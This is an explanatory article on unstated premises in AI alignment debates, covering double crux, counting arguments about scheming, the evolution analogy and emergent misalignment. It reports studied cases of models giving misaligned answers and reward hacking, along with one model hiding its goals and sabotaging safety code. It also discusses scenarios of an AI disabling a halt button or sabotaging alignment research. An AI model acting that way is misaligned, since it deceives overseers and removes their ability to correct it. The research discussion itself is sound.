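# Hidden cruxes and unstated background models in alignment arguments

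## Cruxes, unstated premises and background models

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and on keeping them doing so as they become more capable. Researchers disagree widely about how hard this is. Some think that a very capable system built with present methods would probably cause a catastrophe. Others, who know the same papers and work with the same systems, put the chance at a few percent. The two sides often accept each other's stated premises and still reach opposite conclusions because they differ on something neither has stated, such as how a trained system will behave in situations unlike its training, or what would count as evidence that it is safe.

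A crux is a belief that you could not change without also changing your mind about the question in dispute. A hidden crux is one that neither party has stated and that one or both may not know they rely on. This sense of the word is recent and comes from a technique for conducting disagreements, but the idea that an argument can depend on something unsaid is as old as the study of rhetoric.

### Missing premises

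In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle called the kind of deduction that public speakers use an enthymeme, and noted that a speaker can leave out whatever the audience already knows. A speaker could tell Greeks that Dorieus had won a contest with a crown for its prize just by saying that he had won at Olympia, because they already knew that the prize there was a crown. Later logic textbooks narrowed the word to its usual sense today, an argument with an unstated premise. Leaving premises out saves time and is mostly harmless, but it causes problems when the listener fills the gap with a different premise from the speaker's, or when the speaker has never examined the premise that the argument needs.

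In the argument "this model passed every safety test, so it is safe to release", the conclusion does not follow from the reason alone. The simplest repair is to add "if it passed every test, it is safe to release", which makes the argument valid but only repeats it. A more useful repair is to add a general claim that somebody could deny, such as "a model behaves in use as it behaves under test" or "the tests covered every way in which this model could do serious harm". A critic who refutes one of these claims may not persuade a speaker who was relying on the other.

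In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin treated the rule that connects data to a claim as a separate part of an argument, which he called the warrant. In his example, the data are that Harry was born in Bermuda, and the claim is that Harry is presumably a British subject. The warrant is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects, and its backing is the nationality statutes. The word "presumably" signals that there are exceptions, for example if both of Harry's parents were aliens. Two people can accept the same warrant and still disagree about its backing, or about how many exceptions "generally" allows.

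### Background models

A background model is a person's mostly unstated picture of how a domain works, and it determines how much weight they give each stated premise and each new result. It is harder to write down than a missing premise, which fits in a sentence that both parties can inspect. Someone can supply every missing premise in an argument and still misjudge why the other person rejects it.

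*Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) describes the difference formally. It calls the distance between two people's judgments divergence, and the dissimilarity between how they represent a subject misalignment (a different usage from the misalignment of an AI system with its developers' aims). Its historical example is Galileo and Pope Urban VIII. For the claim S that the sun is the centre of the universe, their divergence is the absolute difference between the probabilities they gave it, |P_G(S) − P_U(S)|, which was large. But early heliocentric and geocentric models made very similar predictions about where the planets would appear in the sky, so an interviewer who asked both men only about things like the date of the next eclipse would have concluded that they agreed.

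Conversely, two people may both believe that vaccines come out of scientific research but disagree about compulsory vaccination because only one of them trusts academic research. An interviewer who never asked about trust would find that they hold the same beliefs but reach opposite conclusions. People can make both errors when they interpret estimates of AI risk. For example, two researchers who each say "10%" may share few of the assumptions behind that number.

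How people interpret an observation also depends on their background models. Astronomers in both camps saw that the stars look the same size all year round, and both took this as confirmation. Geocentrists reasoned that an Earth at the centre stays equally far from every star, while heliocentrists reasoned that stars at an enormous distance would show no change as the Earth moved along its comparatively tiny orbit. More observations of the same sort could not have settled the disagreement, but a prediction about the cycles of Venus did distinguish the two theories.

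Shared evidence sometimes pushes people further apart, and Oktar and colleagues argue that this can be rational. Suppose two people each give a claim a 50% chance of being true, and a commentator asserts it. The first thinks the commentator makes such assertions 80% of the time when they are true and 20% of the time when they are false. The second thinks the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the first moves to 80% and the second to 20%. A further assertion that both treat as independent moves them to about 94% and 6%. Both are reasoning correctly, but they disagree about how the commentator's statements relate to the truth, and until they discuss that, each new statement widens the gap. For the same reason, Oktar and colleagues suggest that an opponent of vaccines who thinks science is corrupt may respond better to evidence that science is relatively unbiased than to another vaccine study.

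### Cruxes and double cruxes

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, developed a method called double crux for getting from conclusions down to the models behind them. Duncan Sabien, then CFAR's curriculum director, explained it publicly in a 2016 post and wrote a second version for the *CFAR Handbook*, which went online in 2022. He says most arguments consist of people pitting their conclusions against each other. In the handbook chapter, *Double Crux*, he asks them to treat a disagreement as "a clash of models" and to look for what in the models produced it.

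The standard example concerns school uniforms. One person believes claim A, that middle school pupils should wear them, and the other rejects it. They look for a second claim, B, on which they also disagree, where the believer would give up A if B turned out to be false and the sceptic would accept A if B turned out to be true. B might be "uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes". If both people agree that B has this role, they share two conditionals: if B then A, and if not B then not A. CFAR's post counts this as a success even before anyone has settled B, because the pair have replaced a disagreement about policy with a question about the world that somebody might be able to research.

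The handbook breaks the search into five steps.

1. Find a disagreement. It can be a plain yes against no, or a difference in confidence, such as 60% against 90%.
2. Operationalize it, which means defining the terms and choosing a specific test case. Whether you should be more outgoing is hard to argue about; whether you should have said hello to Steve in the office yesterday morning is easier.
3. Seek double cruxes. Each person can list their own cruxes alone and then compare lists, or the two can work aloud, saying what they expect to happen and why, and what would make them stop expecting it.
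4. Resonate. Both people spend time imagining that B is true, then that it is false, and check whether their view of A would really move.
5. Repeat. B often gives way to a further claim C, then to D, until the pair reach something that they can look up or test.

The fourth step bears most on hidden cruxes. A person who favours dress codes may sincerely say that the codes reduce distraction and soften class divisions, then see good evidence that they do neither, and still favour them. Sabien notes that such a person has discovered other reasons they had not stated. The stated crux was not the real one, and the person learned this only by trying to imagine losing it, or by actually losing it.

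Taken literally, the definition is very demanding. If giving up B always means giving up A, then A cannot be true while B is false, so a consistent person cannot be more confident of A than of B. By the sceptic's conditional, they cannot be more confident of B than of A either, so anyone who accepts both conditionals must give A and B the same probability. Few opinions about policy or future technology are like that, since people usually hold them for several reasons. Sabien allowed for this, writing that two people might have something like eight partial cruxes, any five of which would be enough, in which case they should say so and carry on. The handbook requires only a B that could change either person's mind.

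Double crux met with a good deal of scepticism, much of it on LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and AI. *Musings on Double Crux (and "Productive Disagreement")*, an essay posted there, observed that the method had hardly spread beyond the circles close to CFAR. Critics most often complained that they could find no public example of the method clearly working in a real disagreement, with the conversation set out in full. Defenders answered that these conversations go best in private, for instance on a walk, where nobody is performing for an audience and it is easier to admit an error. They also pointed to the several hundred people who had learned the method at workshops, many of whom said it helped. Critics considered this weak evidence because those people had chosen, and often paid, to attend. They also suspected that the good faith and curiosity Sabien lists as prerequisites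 would improve any conversation, with or without a search for cruxes.

Defenders most readily cited *Gleanings from Double Crux on "The Craft is Not The Community"* (Constantin, 2017), the blogger Sarah Constantin's write-up of a public session she held with John Salvatier at a CFAR reunion. In an earlier post, Constantin had argued for putting less into the intellectual side of the "rationality community" around CFAR. Salvatier, who was studying how creative thinking works and how to improve it, objected. They agreed that their crux was whether projects like his were making progress. He thought they were, but she had not seen evidence that convinced her. The session ended with both of them clearer about what divided them, but without settling the question. Critics noticed that even this example was a summary and not a transcript.

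So the case for the method rests on testimony, and the handbook chapter concedes that the approach "has yet to receive formal study". The method may also not carry over easily to arguments about AI. Dan, a CFAR staff member, described it as promising for two founders deciding what their start-up should focus on, or for two people weighing direct charitable work against earning money to donate. In both cases, people who want much the same thing are making a practical choice. *Announcing the Double Crux Bot* warns that the bot, which mediates such conversations, is less useful on highly abstract topics. But the concept of a crux does not depend on whether the technique works, and numbers make it more exact.

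### A worked example

Suppose that Ann and Ben are estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe. Neither has mentioned a claim K, that advanced systems will come out of training with goals their developers did not intend and will conceal them. Both nevertheless have a view on it. Each person's overall estimate has to satisfy

P(catastrophe) = P(K) × P(catastrophe if K) + P(not K) × P(catastrophe if not K).

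Ann thinks K is 80% likely. She puts catastrophe at 50% if K is true and at 5% if it is false, which comes to 0.40 + 0.01, or 41%. Ben agrees with both conditional figures but thinks K is only 10% likely, so he arrives at 0.05 + 0.045, or 9.5%. The 31.5-point gap between their estimates equals their 70-point disagreement about K multiplied by the 45 points that K adds to the risk. K is a clean example of a double crux, because if either adopted the other's view of K, they would agree on the risk of catastrophe.

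In a variant with one number changed, Ben still gives K 10% but puts the chance of catastrophe at only 8% if K is true, perhaps because he expects developers to notice such goals and correct them before much happens.

| | P(K) | Catastrophe if K | Catastrophe if not K | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80% | 50% | 5% | 41% |
| Ben, sharing Ann's conditionals | 10% | 50% | 5% | 9.5% |
| Ben, with a weaker conditional | 10% | 8% | 5% | 5.3% |
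| The same Ben, persuaded of K | 80% | 8% | 5% | 7.4% |

Ann might spend a year collecting evidence for K and raise Ben's probability for it to 80%, yet his estimate of catastrophe would rise by only 2.1 percentage points. K remains a crux for Ann, whose estimate would drop to 9.5% if she adopted Ben's original view of it, but it hardly matters for Ben. Their deeper disagreement comes from whatever leads Ann to say 50% and Ben 8% about the same event. Forecasting researchers use similar calculations to measure how much they would expect the answer to a question to change someone's estimate.

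If Ben instead adopted Ann's 50% for the conditional and kept his own 10% for K, he would move from 5.3% to 9.5%, again a small change. He reaches 41% only if he changes both beliefs. Of the 35.7 percentage points between them, 2.1 come from K alone, 4.2 from the conditional alone, and the remaining 29.4 appear only when both change. If Ann and Ben tested one candidate at a time, they would find two weak cruxes and might well conclude that the real one was somewhere else, even though the two together account for the whole disagreement.

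### Where a disagreement can hide

Sometimes the hidden crux is the meaning of a word. Sabien retells a story about Sherman Kent, who worked at the CIA in the 1950s and found that analysts who had agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report meant anything from 20% to 80% by it. In alignment, people define "scheming" differently. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to an AI agent that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, which excludes isolated bad behaviour such as exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. The paper notes that other common definitions, including one by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, cover only systems that behave well in training. Two people using different definitions could give very different odds on "scheming" while expecting the same events. Defining the terms resolves this sort of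 disagreement, which is why the double crux method has people do it near the beginning.

A disagreement over the strength of a conditional is harder to see because both parties agree with the same sentence. Ann and the second Ben would both say that hidden goals in an advanced system "could lead to catastrophe", but she means an even chance and he means about one in twelve. In Toulmin's terms, they accept the same warrant but disagree about how many exceptions it has. People can argue in prose for a long time without noticing such a difference. Asking each of them for a probability exposes it immediately, but does not reveal the background models behind their estimates.

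People can also disagree about the standard of evidence. Constantin and Salvatier agreed on a well-defined crux but could not settle it, partly because they wanted different kinds of proof. Salvatier thought Constantin might be overvaluing formal results, since the most important work happens in the informal stage of a project, when someone is still playing with an idea. Constantin came to accept this about creative work but still wanted to see results of some kind, though not necessarily peer-reviewed ones. A similar stalemate occurs when each party assumes that the burden of proof lies with the other. Someone who thinks an AI system is dangerous until shown to be safe and someone who thinks it is safe until shown to be dangerous can read the same inconclusive experiment, and neither will see a reason to change their mind. Finding a factual crux will not help them much, since they would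 disagree about when there was enough evidence to settle it.

### Arguments written by AI systems

People may soon have to find these gaps in arguments made by AI systems as well as by other people, because researchers propose to hand much of alignment research to AI. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, gives the case for this. Working out how to safely build a superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than any human, could take an enormous amount of work and leave little time for it. If AI speeds up the development of stronger AI while safety research still depends on slow and scarce humans, the humans probably run out of time. Carlsmith dwells on the difficulty of checking the AI systems' results. Some research can be judged by a number that everybody can read, and some by experiments and proofs, as in ordinary science. Part of alignment research,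 which he calls conceptual and compares to philosophy and futurism, can't be judged in either way. In those fields people have little to go on except thinking the matter over, and their record of reaching agreement is poor. He is more hopeful about automating the experimental part first and using it to improve supervision of the rest. Bowkis and colleagues, who describe automation as a leading proposal, argue that even AI agents with no intention of sabotaging the work could produce safety assessments that are compelling and catastrophically wrong, because so many of the tasks are fuzzy and hard to supervise. This could happen, for example, through an ordinary enthymeme, if every stated step survives checking and a reviewer who shares the unstated premise supplies it without noticing.

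## Unstated assumptions about how trained systems generalize

Generalization is how a trained AI system behaves on inputs that were not among its training examples. The examples alone don't determine this behavior, because many rules fit all of them but give different answers on other inputs. So anyone who predicts how a system will behave on new inputs is assuming something about which of these rules training tends to find. That assumption is unstated in some of the best-known arguments about misalignment.

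### Inductive bias

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, gave an example in a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). A network learns to sort pictures into two classes that differ in both shape and colour, so it can get every training picture right by using either feature. When the experimenters swap the colours of the shapes, the network always sorts by colour. The training data didn't favour colour over shape, so the preference must come from the training method and the design of the network.

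An inductive bias is a training method's tendency to settle on some of the solutions that fit the data and not others. Most large AI systems learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly makes small changes to a network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to improve its score on a batch of examples. SGD has its own biases, and the network's architecture and starting parameters add others.

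Many researchers think the main bias is towards simplicity. Given dots that lie along a line, a network is more likely to fit a straight line than an elaborate curve. But Carlsmith (2023) warns in *Scheming AIs* that people use "simple" in several senses. Two people can therefore agree that SGD favours simplicity and mean different things. "Simple" can mean that a short program would reproduce what the network does, though the program's length depends on the programming language, or that the network uses few parameters to do it. Some people call a hypothesis simple when they mean only that it is likely, and in that sense the claim that training favours simple goals is true by definition and predicts nothing.

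### The counting argument

Many goals are compatible with good performance in training, and few of them are what the developers intended. The counting argument concludes from this that a misaligned goal is likely. Carlsmith's careful version concerns scheming, by which he means doing well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later.

Developers might reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, roughly the period over which training pushes the model to do well. The model could score highly because its goal is to collect those coins, because it has another goal that nearly always goes along with collecting them, or because its goal is the reward itself. These goals are all fairly specific. A schemer, which would collect the coins now in order to have more power later, could have far more goals, such as maximizing paperclips, staples, or happiness over all time.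 In this sense there are "more" schemers that score highly than non-schemers, so, other things equal, we should expect SGD to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and does not rest his case on it, because its last step assumes SGD is equally likely to produce any of the individual models. He compares the argument to guessing where Bob ate in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob prefers Mexican food, the ratio is weak evidence of where he went. Counting can also ignore how strongly training selects. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a car, but people still build cars. Suppose there were 2^100 schemer-like goals for each alternative. If each step of SGD at least halves the remaining goals, and the steps select against schemers, 100 extra steps would cancel the ratio, and a very large training run may well have more than a million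 steps.

Carlsmith is persuaded instead by a looser version, which he calls the hazy counting argument. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone has a good reason to think training will avoid it. He admits that this is informal. Taking everything in his report into account, he puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its own situation, is somewhat more capable than a human, and was trained with standard methods on long real-world tasks.

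### The overfitting objection

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. The conditions on the two estimates differ slightly, but that alone would not explain a 250-fold difference.

Belrose and Pope's main argument is a parody. A network overfits when it gets its training examples right but does badly on new ones. Doing well on new inputs requires a fairly specific function, while an overfitting network can do almost anything on them. By the parody's reasoning, there are therefore "more" overfitting networks, so we should expect SGD to produce one. In one of their examples, a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 worked problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of possible input-output tables has about 430 million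 digits. Requiring a table to get the 992 problems right removes only about 4,300 of those digits. Nearly all the remaining tables get most new sums wrong, yet networks trained on this problem do generalize.

Networks can represent solutions that fit the training data but fail on unseen examples, so an inability to represent them does not explain why trained networks generalize. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded failure on a separate set of data. The resulting networks had near-perfect accuracy in training and roughly chance accuracy on unseen examples. They often lay close in parameter space to the networks that ordinary training finds, but in the case Belrose and Pope illustrate, ordinary SGD still reached 98.5% accuracy on unseen examples. This is strong evidence that SGD does not pick uniformly among the functions that fit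 the training data.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to all outcomes when there is no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how you divide up the outcomes. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), a LessWrong post, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. The answer depends on how you choose the chord. It is 1/3 if you pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles, and 1/4 if you pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The post suggests that many disagreements about alignment come from people projecting the same complicated space of possible AI minds onto different simpler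 spaces, then arguing as if they disagreed about the minds.

A commenter replied that friendly goals make up a tiny share of the space of possible goals under almost any description of that space, unless someone writes friendliness into the description. The post's author answered that perhaps a vanishingly small fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet it is not that hard to set up a selection process that reliably produces legs. Nobody knows how hard it is to set up one that reliably produces AI systems that leave people alive. The author still thought counting arguments provide some evidence, which is a weaker position than Belrose and Pope's.

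### What to count

Hubinger objected that Belrose and Pope had counted functions, meaning complete tables of inputs and outputs, when they should have counted the programs or parameter settings that implement them. On a tape of n random bits, a program that needs only L bits leaves the other n − L free to hold anything, so 2^(n − L) possible tapes run it. A program one bit shorter has twice as many tapes. On this count simple functions are common, and functions that amount to a long list of unrelated answers are very rare. It therefore predicts that networks will generalize, so the parody fails.

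But the count now depends on a claim about simplicity, and one reader of Belrose and Pope's essay asked what counting still contributed. The reader cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent played a video game where, during training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to that end and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this. A huge number of strange rules would also have fitted the revised training, but the agent learned the intended one.

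Defenders of the counting argument said that this example differs from scheming because the agent in the game could not plan far ahead. They argued that a system that can will give the right answers in training whatever its goal is, because doing so helps it later. Extra examples of good behaviour therefore would not rule out a misaligned goal the way they ruled out "run to the right". A critic of the counting argument may be imagining today's pattern-learning systems, while a defender imagines a system that is good at strategic planning. Whether training produces such planners is a further dispute about goal-directedness.

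Carlsmith replied to Belrose and Pope by extending the example of Bob. In his version, Bob went golfing in a town with far more cinemas than golf courses. Counting leisure venues would have misled you about what he did, but that doesn't tell you where he ate. Similarly, the evidence on overfitting counts against scheming only if someone can name a property that SGD favours and schemers lack. Behaving the same way on new inputs doesn't rule out schemers, since a schemer pursues the same goal in training and afterwards. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but it may not rule them out either, because a schemer's goal might be simple.

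Belrose and Pope suggest that networks tend towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly in response to subtle signs that it could escape. Scheming also seems to need long chains of if-then reasoning, which are hard to implement if, as they argue, a deep network consists of shallow ones. Carlsmith thought this sort of evidence was more worth pursuing than the philosophical merits of the principle of indifference. If researchers learned which way SGD is biased, they would have little use for a prior that assumes they don't know.

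### The hidden premise in numbers

Suppose 1,000 goals fit the training data and the developers intended one of them. Under a uniform prior, the intended goal has a probability of 0.1%. Now suppose the prior halves with each extra bit needed to specify a goal, and the intended goal is 12 bits simpler than each of its 999 rivals. It then has 2^12 = 4,096 times the weight of each rival, so its probability is 4,096/(4,096 + 999), or about 80%.

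| Intended goal compared with each rival | Probability of the intended goal |
|---|---|
| 12 bits simpler | 80% |
| 10 bits simpler | 51% |
| 5 bits simpler | 3.1% |
| Equally simple | 0.1% |
| 12 bits more complex | about 1 in 4 million |

The number of goals is the same in every row. A gap in the other direction makes the counting argument much stronger, and nobody has measured the gap for a real system. Two people can therefore accept every stated premise of the counting argument and still disagree about where a real system falls in the table. Someone who thinks "do what the developers meant" is a compact idea for a model that already understands people will expect it to be near the top, while someone who thinks human intentions are a long list of special cases will expect it to be near the bottom.

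The rivals may also differ in complexity. The intended goal might keep its 12-bit advantage over 998 of them, while the remaining one, such as "get high ratings from the people who check the work", is two bits simpler than the intended goal. That rival would then get 76% of the probability and the intended goal 19%. The other 998 hardly matter in this case, so a developer who wanted to know the risk would do better to look for the few simplest rivals than to estimate the number of goals.

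Carlsmith's report makes rough estimates of how much simpler a schemer's goal might be and how much extra computation scheming might take. Any capable model needs concepts such as honesty and reward to understand its situation, so a non-schemer needs extra parameters only to point to one of them as its goal. If a model had 2^50 concepts, 50 bits would be enough to pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, that is at most about 50 parameters, or a twenty-billionth of the capacity of a trillion-parameter model. A schemer also has to use computation to work out that it should behave well. If this took ten of the 10,000 sequential steps a model can perform on an input, it would use 0.1% of them. Carlsmith therefore guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal.

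That conclusion depends on why simplicity matters. Carlsmith mostly treats it as mattering because a simpler goal uses fewer parameters, leaving more that can help the model score better. Freeing 50 parameters in a trillion makes a negligible difference. Under the halving rule in the table, the same 50 bits would change the odds by a factor of 2^50, about a million billion. Two people could therefore agree that SGD favours simple goals and that the gap is 50 bits, but disagree about whether the gap matters.

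### The analogy with human evolution

A separate argument for expecting misaligned generalization relies on the example of human evolution. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predicted a "sharp left turn", in which AI systems start to work very well in areas far beyond their training but their alignment fails to generalize with their capabilities. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for leaving descendants, and one result was a sex drive. That worked well until people became capable enough to invent contraception. South Korea's fertility rate had fallen to 0.78 children per woman by 2022. Human intelligence carried over to environments our ancestors never saw, but the connection between what people want and how many descendants they leave did not carry over nearly as well.

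Soares also argues that a false belief or a bad plan causes failures in almost any environment, so a system that learns from its failures is pushed towards competence everywhere. He expects the same asymmetry in AI because nothing comparable pushes the system towards the goals its developers intended. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, compares this with the opposite claim, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities, and attributes the conflict partly to different assumptions about autonomy. People can correct a system in new areas if they keep supervising it there, but not if it acts and learns on its own.

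Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argued that the rapid growth in human abilities depended on a peculiarity of evolution. The animals in a generation perform many billions of learning steps between them, but what they learned is lost when they die, and evolution keeps only a slight change in the balance of inherited traits. Once humans could pass on much more of what they learned through culture, their abilities grew enormously within a short evolutionary time. SGD writes each learning step directly into the parameters, so there is no large amount of lost learning that a later system could start to keep.

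The unstated assumption is about which natural process training resembles. Soares's analogy compares training to natural selection and the trained system to a person. Pope's objection fits a different comparison, in which training resembles what a person learns in a lifetime and natural selection resembles the developers' search for better architectures and training methods. Under Soares's comparison, there has been one large trial, and the creatures it produced did not adopt as their aim the outcome they were selected for. Under the other, the relevant evidence would be whether people come to value what their upbringing rewarded, which they often do, though not reliably.

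*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objected to Pope's standard of evidence. If explaining the mechanism behind one historical development meant that nobody could cite evolution as evidence for anything, the same rule would eliminate nearly every other argument from past cases. The biology is also disputable, since chimpanzees, whales and songbirds pass on learned behaviour too, so culture cannot by itself explain why only humans advanced so rapidly. If humans crossed some threshold in how much culture they could accumulate, AI systems might cross a threshold as well. That would support Soares's view on sudden gains in capability, but it would not show that alignment must fail when those gains occur.

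Other critics reject the analogy as a form of argument. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, complained that the book offers an extended metaphor without clear premises or a theory that data could refute. Stating how training corresponds to natural selection would meet part of this complaint. If the two are alike in the relevant way, models should learn rough substitutes for what developers reward and keep pursuing them even when this no longer produces what developers reward, which researchers can test.

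### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Some experiments test whether a model learns a narrow rule or a broad one when both fit the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 coding tasks, with answers that contained security flaws and did not mention them. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example saying that AI should enslave humans or offering harmful advice. The original GPT-4o never did this on the same questions. In a control experiment, the flawed code was the same, but the training requests explained that the user needed it for a class on computer security. The broad misbehaviour almost disappeared, so it depended on the apparent intent behind the code.

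Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, looked for the inductive bias behind this effect. They found that a model could learn to give bad medical advice while behaving normally on other subjects, but only when they added a penalty for changing its behaviour on those subjects. Without the penalty, it became broadly misaligned. The broad solution fitted the training data more efficiently and was more robust to small changes in the parameters. Experts surveyed before the original result was published had failed to predict it.

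MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, found a similar effect in training closer to what companies do. Their model learned to cheat on programming tasks by exploiting flaws in the scoring. As it did, it began to misbehave in other ways too, and in 12% of trials it tried to sabotage code for a safety research project. Safety training on ordinary chat made it behave well in chat, but not when it acted as an agent. When the researchers instead told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the broader misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

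Someone who shares Soares's background model will read these results as a warning. Developers trained one behaviour and got another they had not asked for, experts failed to foresee it, and safety training fixed only the situations it covered. Someone closer to Belrose and Pope will notice how easy the result was to understand. The models behaved like stock villains rather than acquiring an arbitrary goal from a huge space of possible goals. This suggests that training moves models along broad concepts, such as good and bad, that they already have from human text. If so, good examples should generalize broadly too, and the success of a single change in instructions is encouraging.

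The results are awkward for the strict counting argument, since a uniform draw from all the goals that fit would hardly ever produce such a familiar character. They are also awkward for anyone who assumed that the simplest solution would be the one developers expected. What they imply about scheming is less clear. When researchers asked Anthropic's model about its goals, it often hid them, reasoning privately about malicious goals and then giving a friendly answer. But its training had rewarded cheating, whereas the counting argument predicts hidden aims even when training rewards only good behaviour. As Carlsmith points out, an aligned model and a schemer would both behave well on a test of motives, so two people with different priors can each take good behaviour as what they expected.

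### Whether each model can help align the next

The same difficulty divides people who agree about current systems. Hubinger writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from an internal Anthropic document, that most current large language models are pretty well aligned. He finds it a close choice between what Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, would want on ideal reflection and what a median human would. He is concerned about systems that people can no longer check. He expects more capable models to have misaligned personas that are harder to recognize, and he worries that rewarding success on long tasks will favour systems that seek power and resources. In the comments, he put the chance that each of these problems leads to catastrophe below 50%.

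One reply in that discussion compared the solution to a proof by induction, with Claude 3 Opus as the base case. If model N is aligned, it can help align model N+1, which ends up only slightly more capable than N and is less capable for most of its training. Developers can set a new model's values early, preserve them as it improves, and learn from their failures along the way. The reply also argued that human text gives models a large, well-specified concept of goodness, so it would take a lot of selection to pull them away from it.

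Hubinger agreed that this is the main plan and that it has a reasonable chance of working. But a misaligned model could make the plan fail without taking over the world. It could sabotage safety research and align its successor with itself, perhaps by something as small as reversing a sign in an experiment. He added that Anthropic still relied heavily on people to catch alignment problems.

If each handover has an independent 99% chance of preserving alignment, and failures are permanent, the chance that alignment survives 20 handovers is about 82%. At 95% per handover, it is about 36%. This calculation is too pessimistic if later models or their developers can find and repair earlier failures, and too optimistic if one misaligned model makes the next failure harder to detect. The reply named as cruxes whether values stay stable from one model to the next and whether people could align each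 new model with less and less effort in the cases they can still check.

Evidence from current models helps with the base case much more than with the later steps. In *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike, another alignment researcher at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because their models were not yet really superhuman. Someone who expects each model to be only a little harder to check than the last can treat success so far as good evidence about the next one. Hubinger expects the gap between successive models to widen, so for him the same success is weaker evidence about the models that worry him.

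## Unstated assumptions about optimization and the growth of capabilities

Whether a capable AI system would work against people who try to correct it depends partly on how it gets things done. Optimization is a search for options that score highly by some criterion. Training is a search of this kind over parameters. People disagree about whether the trained system must also search, over actions or plans, and they often settle the question unknowingly by how they define "very capable".

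### Planning and learned habits

Soares and Yudkowsky have long argued that a system that can do very hard tasks must search over plans. If a task takes 30 steps and offers ten options at each, there are 10^30 possible sequences, and nearly all of them fail. A system that finds a successful one in a situation nobody has met before can't be copying it from an example, so on this view something inside the system must be predicting where different sequences lead and choosing between them.

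A search that scores plans only by their chance of success favors plans that remove whatever lowers that chance. Suppose a plan works 60% of the time if the operators can halt the system, and 95% of the time if the system first disables the halt button. The search picks the plan that disables the button. The system doesn't need to fear death or dislike people for this to happen, and the same reasoning applies to almost any goal. People who hold this view therefore expect very different systems to resist being switched off.

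The opposing view is that competence can come from many learned habits. On this view, the search happens during training, which leaves a large stock of responses that work. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a natural case that fits this view, the desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless ground by tracking how far and in what direction it has travelled. The ant doesn't need to compare routes, because natural selection has already produced a method that suits the desert.

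A hard task may break down into thousands of steps that each resemble something in the training data. A system that learns from that data how to draft a contract or fix a bug also learns to ask permission and to stop when told to. It never estimates how likely the whole project is to succeed, so it never calculates that the halt button lowers the odds.

Chess programs can play strongly with or without a search routine in their code. Conventional engines examine millions of positions before each move, while a neural network can play very well by going straight from the position to a move. But such a network has often learned from moves or evaluations that a searching program produced, and it may have learned to look a few moves ahead within its own computations. A defender of the planning view can therefore argue that the network's skill still comes from search. An opponent can answer that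 the search is over by the time anyone uses the network.

Each argument works for some tasks, and the unstated assumption is about which tasks count as very hard. Habits may be enough for tasks that mostly put familiar steps in a new order, but the system has to work out consequences for itself when training is no useful guide to some of the steps and mistakes are too harmful to learn from. Oldenburg and colleagues point out that the ant's method would fail badly in a forest, where obstacles would block the direct way home. Two people can agree that an AI system will do "very hard tasks" and still expect different machinery inside it, because one pictures it maintaining software and the other pictures it founding a new science.

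A system can also plan by using habits it learned in training. A large language model may write out several plans and choose one, which is a form of search. If it judges them roughly as the people who wrote its training text would, it will tend to reject a plan that begins by disabling the halt button. So two people may agree that a system plans but disagree about whether it is dangerous because they haven't discussed how it scores the plans.

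### Picturing different systems

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of artificial general intelligence, thinks that many people who seem to disagree about risk have different kinds of system in mind. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see LLMs as on a smooth path to superintelligence. Many of them, if asked, grant that AI algorithms might change in important ways before then, but he finds that they answer every other question about the future as if no such change were coming. The assumption that algorithms won't change is part of their background model, though they would not state it as a premise.

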